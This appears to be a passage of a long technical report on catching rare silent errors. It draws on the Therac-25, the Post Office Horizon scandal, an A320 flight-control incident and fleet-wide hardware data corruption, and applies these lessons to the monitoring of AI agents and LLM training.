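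According to FAA guidance, exhaustive tests of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states it could be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing down requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process has to be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. It can reduce the number of design errors, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for the formulas above.

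Most agent errors are common enough to measure by inspection. A company can easily distinguish a silent error rate of 2% from one of 0.2% by checking a few thousand tasks. The limits of inspection matter for rare actions that would do serious damage, such as deleting a customer database. To support a claim that this happens less than once in a million tasks, the company would need to check three million tasks and find no such deletion, which would take more than 16 years at 500 tasks a day.

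### When the agent keeps changing

These formulas come from work on equipment that changes little from year to year. The FAA asks for the "mature" failure rate of a part, after early defects have shown up and before it begins to wear out, and expects manufacturers to deal with wear by setting replacement times. An agent may have no mature period. Its developers edit the prompt, its tools change, and the model's supplier replaces the model. The error rate can jump suddenly, as it could have in Wu's system whenever the model began leaving out a line. If the rate in the illustration rose from 2% to 10% the day after a monthly audit, nearly 1,500 errors would have accumulated by the next one.

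A calendar is therefore a poor guide to when to inspect an agent. Under a related FAA allowance for aircraft, manufacturers should measure exposure in flights when a failure depends on the number of flights rather than hours flown. For an agent, changes to the model, the prompt or the tools probably matter more than the date, so operators should test it after each change and audit it regularly for unannounced changes.

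Updating an agent also limits how much evidence a company can collect, because strictly the count of clean tasks goes back to zero with each new version. An agent that handles 500 tasks a day and gets a new prompt every two weeks completes at most 7,000 tasks per version, so even a perfect record can't bring the bound on its failure rate below about 1 in 2,300. Developers will often be right that a small edit to the wording shouldn't wipe out all the earlier evidence, but that is the kind of prior belief Littlewood and Strigini had in mind, and the test results don't support it.

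The assumption that errors are independent is also unsafe. Suppose a test set has 3,000 tasks, made by rewording each of 100 scenarios 30 times. If the agent handles every version of a scenario the same way, the company has in effect run 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. In live work, one blocked lookup can produce hundreds of wrong answers in an afternoon. A company that averages 150 uncorrected errors could then have almost none for most of the year and thousands after one bad week.

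FAA guidance defines a "single failure" as any failure or set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent of each other, and the rule does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. By that standard, if an agent and a checker built on the same model both failed, this would count as a single failure until someone showed that the two failures were independent.

A test result also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose 5% of live requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the agent gets all of them wrong. The true error rate is at least 5%, even if the agent has passed a million tests. A random sample of completed live tasks avoids this problem because it includes unexpected requests in proportion to how often they occur. The sample still has to be recent, because one taken in October would not contain the requests that arrive during a holiday sale.

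## Investigations of software defects that went unnoticed

A random sample of live tasks will usually include frequent errors, but rarely one that requires an unusual sequence of events. Much of what engineers know about such defects comes from investigations that began after someone was harmed. The three cases here involve a radiation machine, an accounting system and an airliner. The airliner's manufacturer acted within a month, while the accounting case took about twenty years.

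### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven hospitals and clinics in the US and Canada had one. Between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, which Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed from lawsuits and regulators' files. (This is Clark Turner, not the sociologist Barry Turner.)

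The machine treated shallow tumors with electrons, using magnets to spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumors, it produced X-rays by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and a filter evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the machine would fire the full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

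An operator typed the prescription at a terminal outside the treatment room. One part of the program then set the beam while another, running at the same time, moved the turntable. Most treatments used X-rays, so operators often typed "x" when they meant "e" for electrons, then went back to correct it. Setting the beam's magnets took about eight seconds. The program should have checked for corrections throughout, but after the first of several delays it cleared the flag that triggered this check. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

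In March 1986, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and simulations later indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose meter. Therac-25s often stopped for harmless reasons (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 such stops on some days), so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

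Patients were the first to notice the Therac-25 overdoses. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL, the manufacturer, and got much the same answer. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's striped burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. It gave a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the same assurance in March, although it already knew about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario.

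Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received an overdose. Both men died. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her and practiced until he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster. Two days after the second accident, AECL had measured a dose of 25,000 rads. Confirming the defect took about ten months from the first overdose, but only a couple of days once someone repeated the operator's keystrokes at her speed. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether the same defect had injured the woman in Marietta.

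The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. During setup, one routine ran several hundred times and added one to a variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. The beam came on while the turntable was still in the position for aligning the patient, with only a mirror in the way, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

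AECL spent a week examining the hardware before it looked at the software and found this flaw. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the flaw had probably also caused the Hamilton overdose eighteen months earlier. AECL had blamed that accident on a faulty switch, although it could never make the switch fail. It then told hospitals that its repairs had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima physicist later said this claim was why staff had not believed that their first patient had received an overdose.

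AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had the same data-entry defect because it shared some software with the Therac-25. Nobody had noticed the defect, since independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on when it occurred. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew up to three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then stopped blowing for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions were triggering the same bug. The circuits had protected patients but also made a dangerous defect look like a nuisance. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25, and its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

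A sensor that measured the turntable's position independently of the computer would have exposed the Yakima fault. A consultant recommended one to the Hamilton clinic in September 1985, and Canadian regulators asked AECL for one that November, but AECL did not agree to add it until 1987. The sensor alone would probably not have caught the Tyler fault, because the turntable there was in a permitted position. Catching it required a circuit to shut off the beam after one overly strong pulse, which AECL first proposed in June 1986, two months after the second Tyler accident.

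### The Post Office Horizon system

Therac-25 patients had burns to show their doctors, but British postmasters had only their own word to dispute the figures on a computer screen.

Around September 1999, the Post Office began moving its branch accounts to Horizon, a system whose supplier is now part of Fujitsu. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), by the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, explains that bugs sometimes made branch accounts show losses or gains that had not occurred. For example, if a customer paid a £500 bill in cash and the software recorded the payment twice, the accounts would show £1,000 coming in, but the till would contain only £500, so the branch would appear to be £500 short.

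The false shortfalls looked exactly like theft, which helped hide the defect. The Post Office also insisted that its data were always accurate and held postmasters liable for the apparent losses. Some Fujitsu employees had known before the rollout that the system could produce false losses and gains. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew this or should have known it.

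The law made the defect harder to expose. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to the EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, anyone who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden of proof to the side relying on it. But a postmaster was badly placed to show this, because the people who knew about the bugs worked for Fujitsu and the Post Office.

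Postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as they had it. The Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales on the strength of Horizon data from 2000 until 2013. Many hundreds of people across the UK were wrongly convicted, and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses. In 2019, roughly twenty years after the rollout began, a High Court judge confirmed the problem by accepting the main arguments of about 555 claimants. Technical difficulty caused little of that delay, since some Fujitsu staff had known about the problem from the start.

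Comparing Horizon's records with those kept elsewhere could have revealed some of the errors much sooner. In the example of the bill, the company that issued it would have had a record of one payment. The false gains were another clue, because theft cannot explain why a branch has too much money. Typing mistakes can also produce a surplus, so unexplained surpluses would not have proved that the software was at fault, but they would have been a good reason to investigate.

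Williams had assumed that the version of the software introduced in 2017 was more robust, but he now thinks that evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters may not support this, and he plans to explain why in a later volume of the inquiry's report. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the remaining report. In early 2025, the government asked for views on changing the legal presumption. The presumption still applied when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform, after the first volume came out that July.

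### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped without input from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident investigators (BEA), reports that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The airplane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report summarized in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The pilots diverted to Tampa.

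The suspected defect is in the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the airplane's pitch and roll. BEA thinks the drop probably happened during a switchover between two of them. Airbus, quoted by AirInsight (2025), says intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need. If so, this was silent data corruption with an outside cause, unlike corruption from the manufacturing defects that operators find in computer processors.

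Corruption of this kind is easy to mistake for a broken part. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported on 5 November that the faulty unit had been replaced and the airplane was back in service. Replacing the unit would fix the problem if the old one had worn out, but if radiation had changed a value in a vulnerable computer, the same thing could happen to the replacement or to another A320. AECL had similarly treated the Hamilton overdose as a problem with a switch.

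The people on board noticed the failure at once, but Airbus took 29 days to connect it to the rest of the fleet. On 28 November it asked airlines to take immediate action. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that most of the jets needed only a simple software update, while about 1,000 older ones would be grounded until they got new hardware. The European regulator issued an emergency directive that also prohibited airlines from putting an affected ELAC back into a modified airplane.

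Regulators acted before investigators had established the cause. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* describes the ELAC as a possible factor. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the board's records, lists the case as a factual report, which normally precedes a finding of probable cause. The Tyler cancer center, by contrast, put its Therac-25 back into service 17 days after the first accident there because tests had found nothing wrong.

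It is harder to say which check would have exposed the A320 problem sooner. Engineers might have found it in a ground test by deliberately corrupting values inside the computer and seeing whether it still sent a sensible command. Comparing each command with a separately calculated one before the elevators moved might also have caught it. How well either check would have worked depends on where the data became corrupted.

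### What a collection of accidents leaves out

These rare, bizarre and dangerous defects may not be typical of software. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984) looked at defects more broadly. It assumed that each defect causes problems at random while a program is running, at its own average rate, and used IBM's service data to estimate how these rates were distributed.

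About a third of the defects were so rare that a customer would encounter any particular one only about once in 5,000 years of use. A few much more common defects caused most of the trouble, and customers tended to find those early. Adams concluded that once code has been used for a long time, a typical customer should fix problems as they occur instead of installing every available correction, partly because corrections can introduce new defects.

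Rare defects still matter because a program can have so many of them. A program with 1,000 defects that each cause a problem once in 5,000 years will have a problem about once every five years at each site, nearly always from a new defect. Fixing the defect that caused the last problem will make almost no difference. Leveson and Turner drew a similar conclusion from the Therac-25 accidents. They argued that there will always be another software bug and that AECL's repairs to individual bugs did not make the machine safe.

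Adams measured the benefit of a fix by the number of problems it would prevent, so the advice to wait suits office software better than a radiation machine, where one problem may kill someone. His data also included only defects that somebody had found. The study probably undercounts silent defects, because a program that gives a wrong answer without an error may never prompt a service call.

This problem is more severe in accident investigations, because a defect enters the record only if it causes harm, someone recognizes the harm as unusual, and someone traces it to the software. The Therac-20 defect caused no harm and would probably have stayed unknown if the Therac-25 had not shared it. The first Yakima overdose nearly went unrecognized, because the hospital had recorded it as "cause unknown" and reconsidered only when a second patient developed the same striped burn a year later. If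 the second overdose had happened at another hospital, the first might still be unexplained. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA heard about fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

Investigations cannot show how common such defects are. The Tyler center had treated more than 500 patients before its first overdose, but dividing its two accidents by its number of patients would not give the machine's accident rate. Tyler is famous because it had accidents, and other clinics used the same machine for years without reporting any. For the same reason, a company that collected its agent's ten worst mistakes would learn a lot about how the agent can fail, but not whether it makes a mistake in one task out of a hundred or one out of a million.

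### Applying the lessons to an agent that edits accounts

Suppose a property company uses an agent to match bank payments to tenants' accounts and charge late fees. The agent credits one tenant's rent payment to another tenant with the same surname, then charges the tenant who paid a £40 late fee.

An independent interlock could have blocked the fee. This would be a conventional program that looks for a matching payment in the bank's records before any fee goes out. It should read those records directly, because a program that reads the agent's summary will repeat the agent's mistakes. The agent should not be able to edit or disable the interlock. At Yakima, the skipped check was also a software interlock, but it was in the same program as the routine that broke it.

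Interlocks have the strongest evidence of any practice here, because the two Therac models come close to a natural experiment. Both had the same data-entry defect, but only the model without the protective circuits injured anyone. The company should also count how often its interlock blocks a fee. Thirty blocked fees in a week, like the blown fuses in Chicago, would be a sign that something is wrong even though no tenant has paid a wrongful charge. The interlock would still miss some errors, such as a wrongful fee for a tenant whose mother pays the rent from her own account.

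A second practice is to pool reports from different sites. A fault that appears once in twenty years at one property company will appear about ten times a year across 200 companies that use the same agent. Each company could blame its tenant, but the agent's supplier would see ten similar complaints. The supplier may have reasons to keep quiet, though, as AECL did. Therac-25 users formed their own group, and when they met the manufacturer and regulators in March 1987, the participants agreed on a course of action in one day. Companies that use the same agent could likewise share their reports directly.

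The company should also treat a tenant's complaint as evidence. Suppose the agent gets 2% of accounts wrong, half of the affected tenants complain, and 1% of tenants with correct accounts complain by mistake or in bad faith. Out of 10,000 accounts, the company would receive 100 justified complaints and 98 unjustified ones. About half the complaints would be right, even though the agent handles 98% of accounts correctly. A company that dismissed complaints because the agent is usually right would be repeating the Post Office's mistake. It doesn't have to believe every tenant, but it should suspend the fee and have someone check the bank records without relying on the agent's version of events.

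That check is possible only if the company has kept suitable records. The Marietta clinic had turned off the feature that printed each treatment's data, and AECL later told users that the machine didn't have enough memory for an audit trail. Leveson and Turner point out that an investigator without such records cannot tell whether a sensor gave the wrong reading, the software issued the wrong command, or the equipment failed to carry it out. Without records, the property company would likewise not know whether the bank sent the wrong name, the model misread it, or the database saved the payment in the wrong place.

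The logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend would usually settle this, provided they included the bank's original entry and the tenant's balance before and after each change. The company should store them where the agent cannot alter them. Hager could reproduce the Tyler fault because the operator remembered her keystrokes and the program responded the same way each time. An agent may handle the same payment correctly on the next attempt, so failing to reproduce an error would be even weaker evidence that it never happened.

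## Measurements of silent data corruption in computer fleets

Unlike accident investigators, companies with large fleets of computers can measure how common a silent defect is by giving every machine the same calculation and counting the wrong answers. Engineers have measured corruption in stored data, in processors and, more recently, in the training of language models.

### Checksums and scrubbing

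In 2008 Lakshmi Bairavasundaram and colleagues published a study of 1.53 million disks in NetApp storage systems. Over 41 months, these systems recorded more than 400,000 cases in which data read from a disk did not match its checksum. All of these cases came from 3,855 disks, about one in 400, so an affected disk had roughly 100 on average. The problem affected 0.86 percent of the cheaper disks and 0.065 percent of the more expensive ones.

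A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer piece of data. For example, a program might store the digits 4, 7 and 2 along with their sum, 13. If it later reads back 4, 9 and 2, the digits add up to 15, so something has changed. Real checksums use more elaborate arithmetic, because a plain sum would miss two swapped digits. With an end-to-end checksum, the storage software calculates the checksum before the data leaves for the disk and again when the data comes back, so the check covers the cables, the adapters and the disk's internal software as well as the disk itself. The check needs no reference answer, because the match between data and checksum is an invariant.

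If a disk silently ignores an instruction to write, the old data still matches the old checksum. NetApp's systems also stored a label with each block to identify where it belonged, which catches some of these lost writes.

Even a good checksum detects corruption only when the data is read. Storage systems usually keep enough redundant information to rebuild a failed disk from the others, but a block on one of those other disks may have gone bad years ago in a file that nobody opens. The system would then find the bad block during the rebuild, when no spare copy is left. To avoid this, storage systems read all their disks in the background and repair any bad blocks while the redundant information is still available. Engineers call this scrubbing. It is a failure-finding task, like starting a hospital's emergency generator on a schedule. Bairavasundaram and colleagues also found that corruption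 on different disks in the same system was not independent, so multiplying two disks' corruption rates would underestimate the chance that both are bad.

Checksums can't detect errors that were already in the data before it was stored. If a processor miscalculates a bank balance as £90 instead of £900, the program will calculate a valid checksum for £90, and every later check will pass. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba Cloud requires its developers to verify checksums after every read or write of user data. These checks still miss errors that a processor makes while updating the data.

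### The core that got 1.1⁵³ wrong

A server, or machine, contains one or more processors, each with many cores that can calculate independently. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how a single faulty core made data disappear from a database at Facebook (now Meta).

The database stored its files compressed. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one core, this calculation sometimes returned zero for files that were not empty. The program skipped these files without reporting an error, so they were missing from its output. Eventually the database's query system reported data loss.

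Engineers turned on logging at every step and traced the problem to one machine, whose own logs showed nothing wrong. The errors seemed random because the work was spread across several cores, but they became consistent when the engineers ran it as a single sequence. Core 59 always gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. It also gave 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷. Someone might question a size of zero, but 32,809 looks as plausible as the correct answer.

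The engineers still had to find the faulty instruction. The program was written in Scala and translated into machine instructions only as it ran, so they had no ready-made list of what the processor had executed. The first list they extracted was 430,000 lines long, and they gradually cut it to 60 lines that still produced the wrong answer. Like Fritz Hager's practiced typing at the Tyler cancer center, the short program made an intermittent fault reproducible. The engineers also used it as a known-answer test for the rest of the fleet and found other machines with the same problem.

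### Machines, processors and cores

Google had a similar experience when a data-analysis system began to give wrong answers after a change to widely shared code. The new code was correct, but it made heavier use of instructions that programs had rarely needed, and a few machines executed those instructions incorrectly. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) calls a core that develops such errors "mercurial". Google kept its exact rates secret for business reasons, but *Unreliability At Scale* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) quotes the company's rough estimate of a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines.

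This rate is the number of faulty cores divided by the number of machines. Suppose a company finds three faulty cores in 3,000 machines with 50 cores each. The rate is one faulty core per 1,000 machines, but only one core in 50,000 is faulty, so confusing the two figures would produce an error of a factor of 50.

Liu and colleagues report that Alibaba tested more than a million processors and found that 3.61 in every 10,000, or about one in 2,800, made errors that could silently corrupt data. If each machine had two processors, about one machine in 1,400 would have a faulty processor, which is close to Google's estimate.

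Meta wrote in 2025 that silent data corruption occurs at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, counting both ordinary processors and specialized AI chips. It compared this with an older figure of one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays and similar disturbances, and attributed the higher rate to increasingly dense circuits. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) had already used the one-in-a-thousand figure. It is best read as an order of magnitude, and at that rate a fleet of a million devices would contain about a thousand faulty ones.

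None of these rates measures how often a faulty device gives a wrong answer, and core 59 gave correct answers most of the time. The rates are also probably underestimates, because they include only detected defects.

### Looking for bad processors

A faulty processor can easily pass a test. Dixit and colleagues found that errors may occur only with particular numbers, at particular voltages and clock speeds, or in a hot part of a data center. Some appear only with age. In one experiment, a device did the same calculation every day for six months before it got the answer wrong. Manufacturers and installers test each processor for hours or days before it goes into service, but the owner has to keep testing it to catch these defects.

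Meta's offline testing system, Fleetscanner, tests machines when they are due for an upgrade or repair. Once a machine's work has moved to other machines, Fleetscanner runs a set of calculations on it and compares the results with the known answers. A machine that passes goes back to work, and one that fails goes into quarantine for investigation. Fleetscanner tested the average machine about once every 180 days in 2022, and by 2025 it was covering the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. If a test always caught the fault, a fault that began at a random time would stay hidden for an average of 90 days under the older schedule and no more than 30 under the newer one.

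A second system, Ripple, tests machines while they do live work. Its tests must be short so that users don't notice a slowdown, and Meta's engineers first measured how much testing each kind of work could tolerate. Ripple runs about 2.5 billion tests a month, which take about 40 milliseconds each on average, compared with about a minute for a Fleetscanner test. Ripple also finds some faults that Fleetscanner can't, because certain errors occur only when a core switches frequently between tasks.

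Hardware Sentinel analyzes exceptions instead of running tests. Exceptions are the errors that occur when a program attempts something impossible, such as reading memory that doesn't exist. A software bug should cause exceptions on any core that runs the program, so if they cluster on one core, that core is probably defective. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms testing by 41 percent, but doesn't specify the measure. The method would miss a defective core that never caused exceptions and only produced plausible wrong numbers, like 32,809.

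Dixit and colleagues compared Fleetscanner and Ripple on one family of processor defects. Both systems could find 70 percent of the defects that either found, but Ripple did so within 15 days, while Fleetscanner needed about six months. Only Fleetscanner could find another 23 percent, and only Ripple the last 7 percent. (Meta's 2022 blog post says that the remaining 30 percent needed offline testing, but its table gives the split reported here.) The results support using both systems, because a company that had only Ripple would miss almost a quarter of the known defects, however often it ran the tests.

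These percentages leave out any defects that both systems missed. A standard method gives an estimate of only two, which is probably too low. Ripple found 70 of the 93 defects that Fleetscanner found, or about 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of all defects, then its total of 77 implies that there were about 102, two more than the 100 that the systems found between them. This assumes that defects hidden from one system are no harder for the other to find, which is unlikely because Meta's engineers adapted Ripple's tests from the ones they used offline. Hardware Sentinel's better results also suggest that testing misses much more than 2 percent.

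### Finding the corrupted data

A periodic test can show that a core is bad but not which of its past results were wrong. Liu and colleagues identify this as the main limit of such testing. A core that went bad just after a test could corrupt customers' accounts for months.

A company can catch wrong results as they occur by doing each calculation twice and comparing the answers. Running a complete second copy of a program more than doubles the computing power and memory it needs. Comparing the two copies instruction by instruction makes a program about 50 times slower and requires special hardware.

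Orthrus, the system that Liu and colleagues built, reduces the cost by repeating only part of the work. They noticed that most of the code in a cloud application handles tasks such as receiving requests and deciding what to do next, and never changes users' data. In Memcached, a widely used data store, this code is more than 20 times as long as the code that reads and changes data. Orthrus protects users' data with checksums while it passes through the longer part, and repeats only the operations in the shorter part:

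1. A developer marks the operations that handle users' data, such as adding an entry to a table.
2. When one of these operations runs, Orthrus saves its inputs, its result and the state of the relevant data.
3. A different core repeats the operation from the same starting point.
4. If the two results differ, Orthrus stops the application.

When Orthrus lacks the spare computing power to repeat every operation, it repeats only a sample. It favors operations it hasn't checked recently, because a defective core tends to keep making errors in the same operation. It also favors the kinds of instructions that most often go wrong, such as arithmetic on fractions.

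Liu and colleagues tested Orthrus by planting errors modeled on those seen in real processors. Orthrus caught 87 percent of the resulting data corruptions with one core set aside for checking, and 96 percent with four. It slowed the applications by about 4 percent. It ran its checks within about 40 microseconds, compared with weeks or months for a periodic test. How well these detection rates apply to real errors depends on how closely the planted errors resemble them.

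Orthrus can miss errors even when it samples an operation. If an error makes the program look up an entry when it should have added one, Orthrus will repeat the lookup and confirm that it was done correctly. It would also miss an error that both cores made in exactly the same way, though Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely because the second core is separate hardware. One of Google's cases shows why the check needs a separate core. A faulty core encrypted data incorrectly but made a matching error when it decrypted the data, so the result looked correct on that core but was gibberish when decrypted on any other.

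### Corruption in model training

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, for weeks or months. At each step, the GPUs process a batch of text and calculate gradients, which show how to adjust the model's internal numbers (weights) to reduce its prediction error (loss). The GPUs combine their gradients before updating the model, so one GPU's mistake can affect every copy of the model.

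*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated such corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that silent corruption and other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent of the total, in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. All of these figures depend on someone noticing a problem.

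Ma and colleagues studied how undetected corruption affects model training. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their software ran every operation in a fixed order, so healthy machines always produced exactly the same numbers and any difference had to come from corruption.

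The researchers compared the two machines' results after each part of the calculation to see where errors arose, and replaced the faulty machine's numbers with the correct ones before going on. On the worst machine, almost 3 percent of the numbers in one part of the calculation were wrong, while a few machines produced no errors in this setup. The comparisons seem to have reduced the number of errors by leaving the hardware less busy. One machine produced errors only occasionally with these frequent comparisons, but at every training step when the comparisons were less frequent.

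When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from the correct ones, but the loss stayed almost identical. Engineers usually watch the loss to see whether training is going well, so they would not have detected this drift.

The drift often did little harm. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had been reordered. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and its model scored zero on a test where the healthy model scored 91 percent. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another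 experiment on faulty hardware, likewise found that the damage depends heavily on how stable the training is.

Ma and colleagues tried to detect the errors with a form of checksum for matrix multiplication, the most common calculation in training, but the checksum was unreliable. They concluded that repeating some of the computation might be the best option.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately introduced errors into matrix multiplication on one GPU by flipping single bits, the ones and zeros that make up a number. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, and only flips in the exponent, which can turn a tiny number into an enormous one, had a measurable effect. Errors did the most damage when they occurred while the GPU was calculating the gradient.

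They found that a standard safeguard can itself fail silently. To stop a very large gradient from damaging the model, training software multiplies the gradient by the maximum allowed size divided by its computed size. If an error makes the computed size infinite, this factor becomes zero, so the gradient disappears and the model learns nothing from that batch. In a training run on thousands of GPUs, all of their work for that step could be lost.

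Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector for sudden jumps in the size of the updates to a model. Repeating a training step normally gives the same update, so the software repeats the step when the detector finds a jump. In models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, planted errors raised the final loss noticeably (from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model), and using the detector brought it back to normal. The detector slowed training by about 1 percent. Without it, each planted error set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps.

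However, the size of the jump may be a poor guide to the harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in different parts of a model and compared the immediate effect on the loss with the effect at the end of training. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers a language model uses to decide which earlier words are relevant to the current one, hardly changed the loss at first but did some of the most lasting damage. Errors in several other parts caused large jumps that soon faded.

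Xia and colleagues therefore combined several kinds of protection. Their system calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For other parts of the model, it compares each GPU with the median of the rest and repeats the step if a GPU is an outlier.

They protected the gradient without trying to detect errors. The system multiplies every gradient by 32,768 during the calculation, then divides it by the same number before updating the model. This helps because most of the important exponent bits in a very small number are zero, and flipping a zero to a one makes the number much larger. When the number is larger to begin with, more of those bits are already one, and flipping a one to a zero makes the number smaller, which does little harm.

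On two small models, the complete system kept training close to normal even when each planted fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, enough to make unprotected training collapse. The system slowed training by 1.65 percent on one model and 6.76 percent on the other. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, scaling the gradients provided most of the protection. In a separate test of faults this small, the comparison between GPUs caught only 17 of 48 on one model and 7 of 48 on the other. Xia and colleagues also tested Altenbernd's approach, which reduced the damage but slowed training by 11 to 12 percent in their setup, compared with the original 1 percent.

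Both experiments switched off the planted errors while repeating a step, so they show how well recalculation works when the second attempt is correct. This is realistic for a temporary fault but less so for a GPU with a permanent defect, which might produce the same error again. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the second result to differ from the first in most cases, because a GPU doesn't always assign the same work to the same circuits.

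A defect that repeats is easier to track down. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes SDCHunter, a system at the Chinese technology company ByteDance that finds defective GPUs by replaying the exact work and data that caused a problem. General stress tests often miss these GPUs because the GPUs fail only with particular data. ByteDance has used SDCHunter to deal with 40 incidents. Meta sometimes narrows the search by repeating a few training steps on smaller and smaller groups of machines. With 1,024 machines, halving the group each time would isolate the faulty one in ten rounds if the error came back every time.

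Other researchers have tried to reduce the overhead of checking enough to run it all the time. Large training jobs already do some calculations twice, because discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later saves memory. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, compares the two results to check for errors, which adds little overhead.

### What these methods depend on

All of these methods work because the calculation has a defined correct result, as 1.1⁵³ does. Even in computing, defining that result sometimes takes effort. Computers round fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Ma and colleagues had to fix the order of operations before they could treat every difference as an error. Otherwise, they would have had to decide how large a difference was suspicious, and small corruptions could have passed as rounding.

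The methods also depend on the fault being confined to one device. Orthrus can use a second core as a check, and Xia and colleagues can compare a GPU with its neighbors, because the other hardware is probably working. If every chip of one model had the same design flaw, all the copies would produce the same wrong answer. A known-answer test could still expose the flaw if the expected answer came from a source other than those chips.

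Finally, the work has to be safe to repeat. Recalculating a sum or a gradient changes nothing outside the computer. When an operation reads the clock, generates a random number or uses the network, Orthrus reuses the recorded result instead of repeating the operation, so it can't check whether that result was right. This gap is minor for the cloud applications that Liu and colleagues examined, where such operations made up 0.04 percent of the instructions. But an agent's work may consist largely of actions, such as sending emails or issuing refunds, that nobody would want to repeat just to check them.

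## Production records of silent agent errors

An agent's live work rarely has a known answer, as 1.1⁵³ does, so operators tend to learn about silent errors from records they examine after someone notices a problem. Wu argues that an incident report for an agent should always state how long the failure stayed silent and who noticed it. Published records with both details seem to be rare. Wu provides both for one small system, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published investigations with enough dates to work out most of these details.

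### One assistant over eight weeks

The study examines Wu's own assistant, which runs on a single Mac and exchanges messages over WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant's scheduled jobs include an evening digest and a nightly search for connections in Wu's notes. The study excludes obvious crashes and covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which something went wrong in the live system while every automated indicator looked normal.

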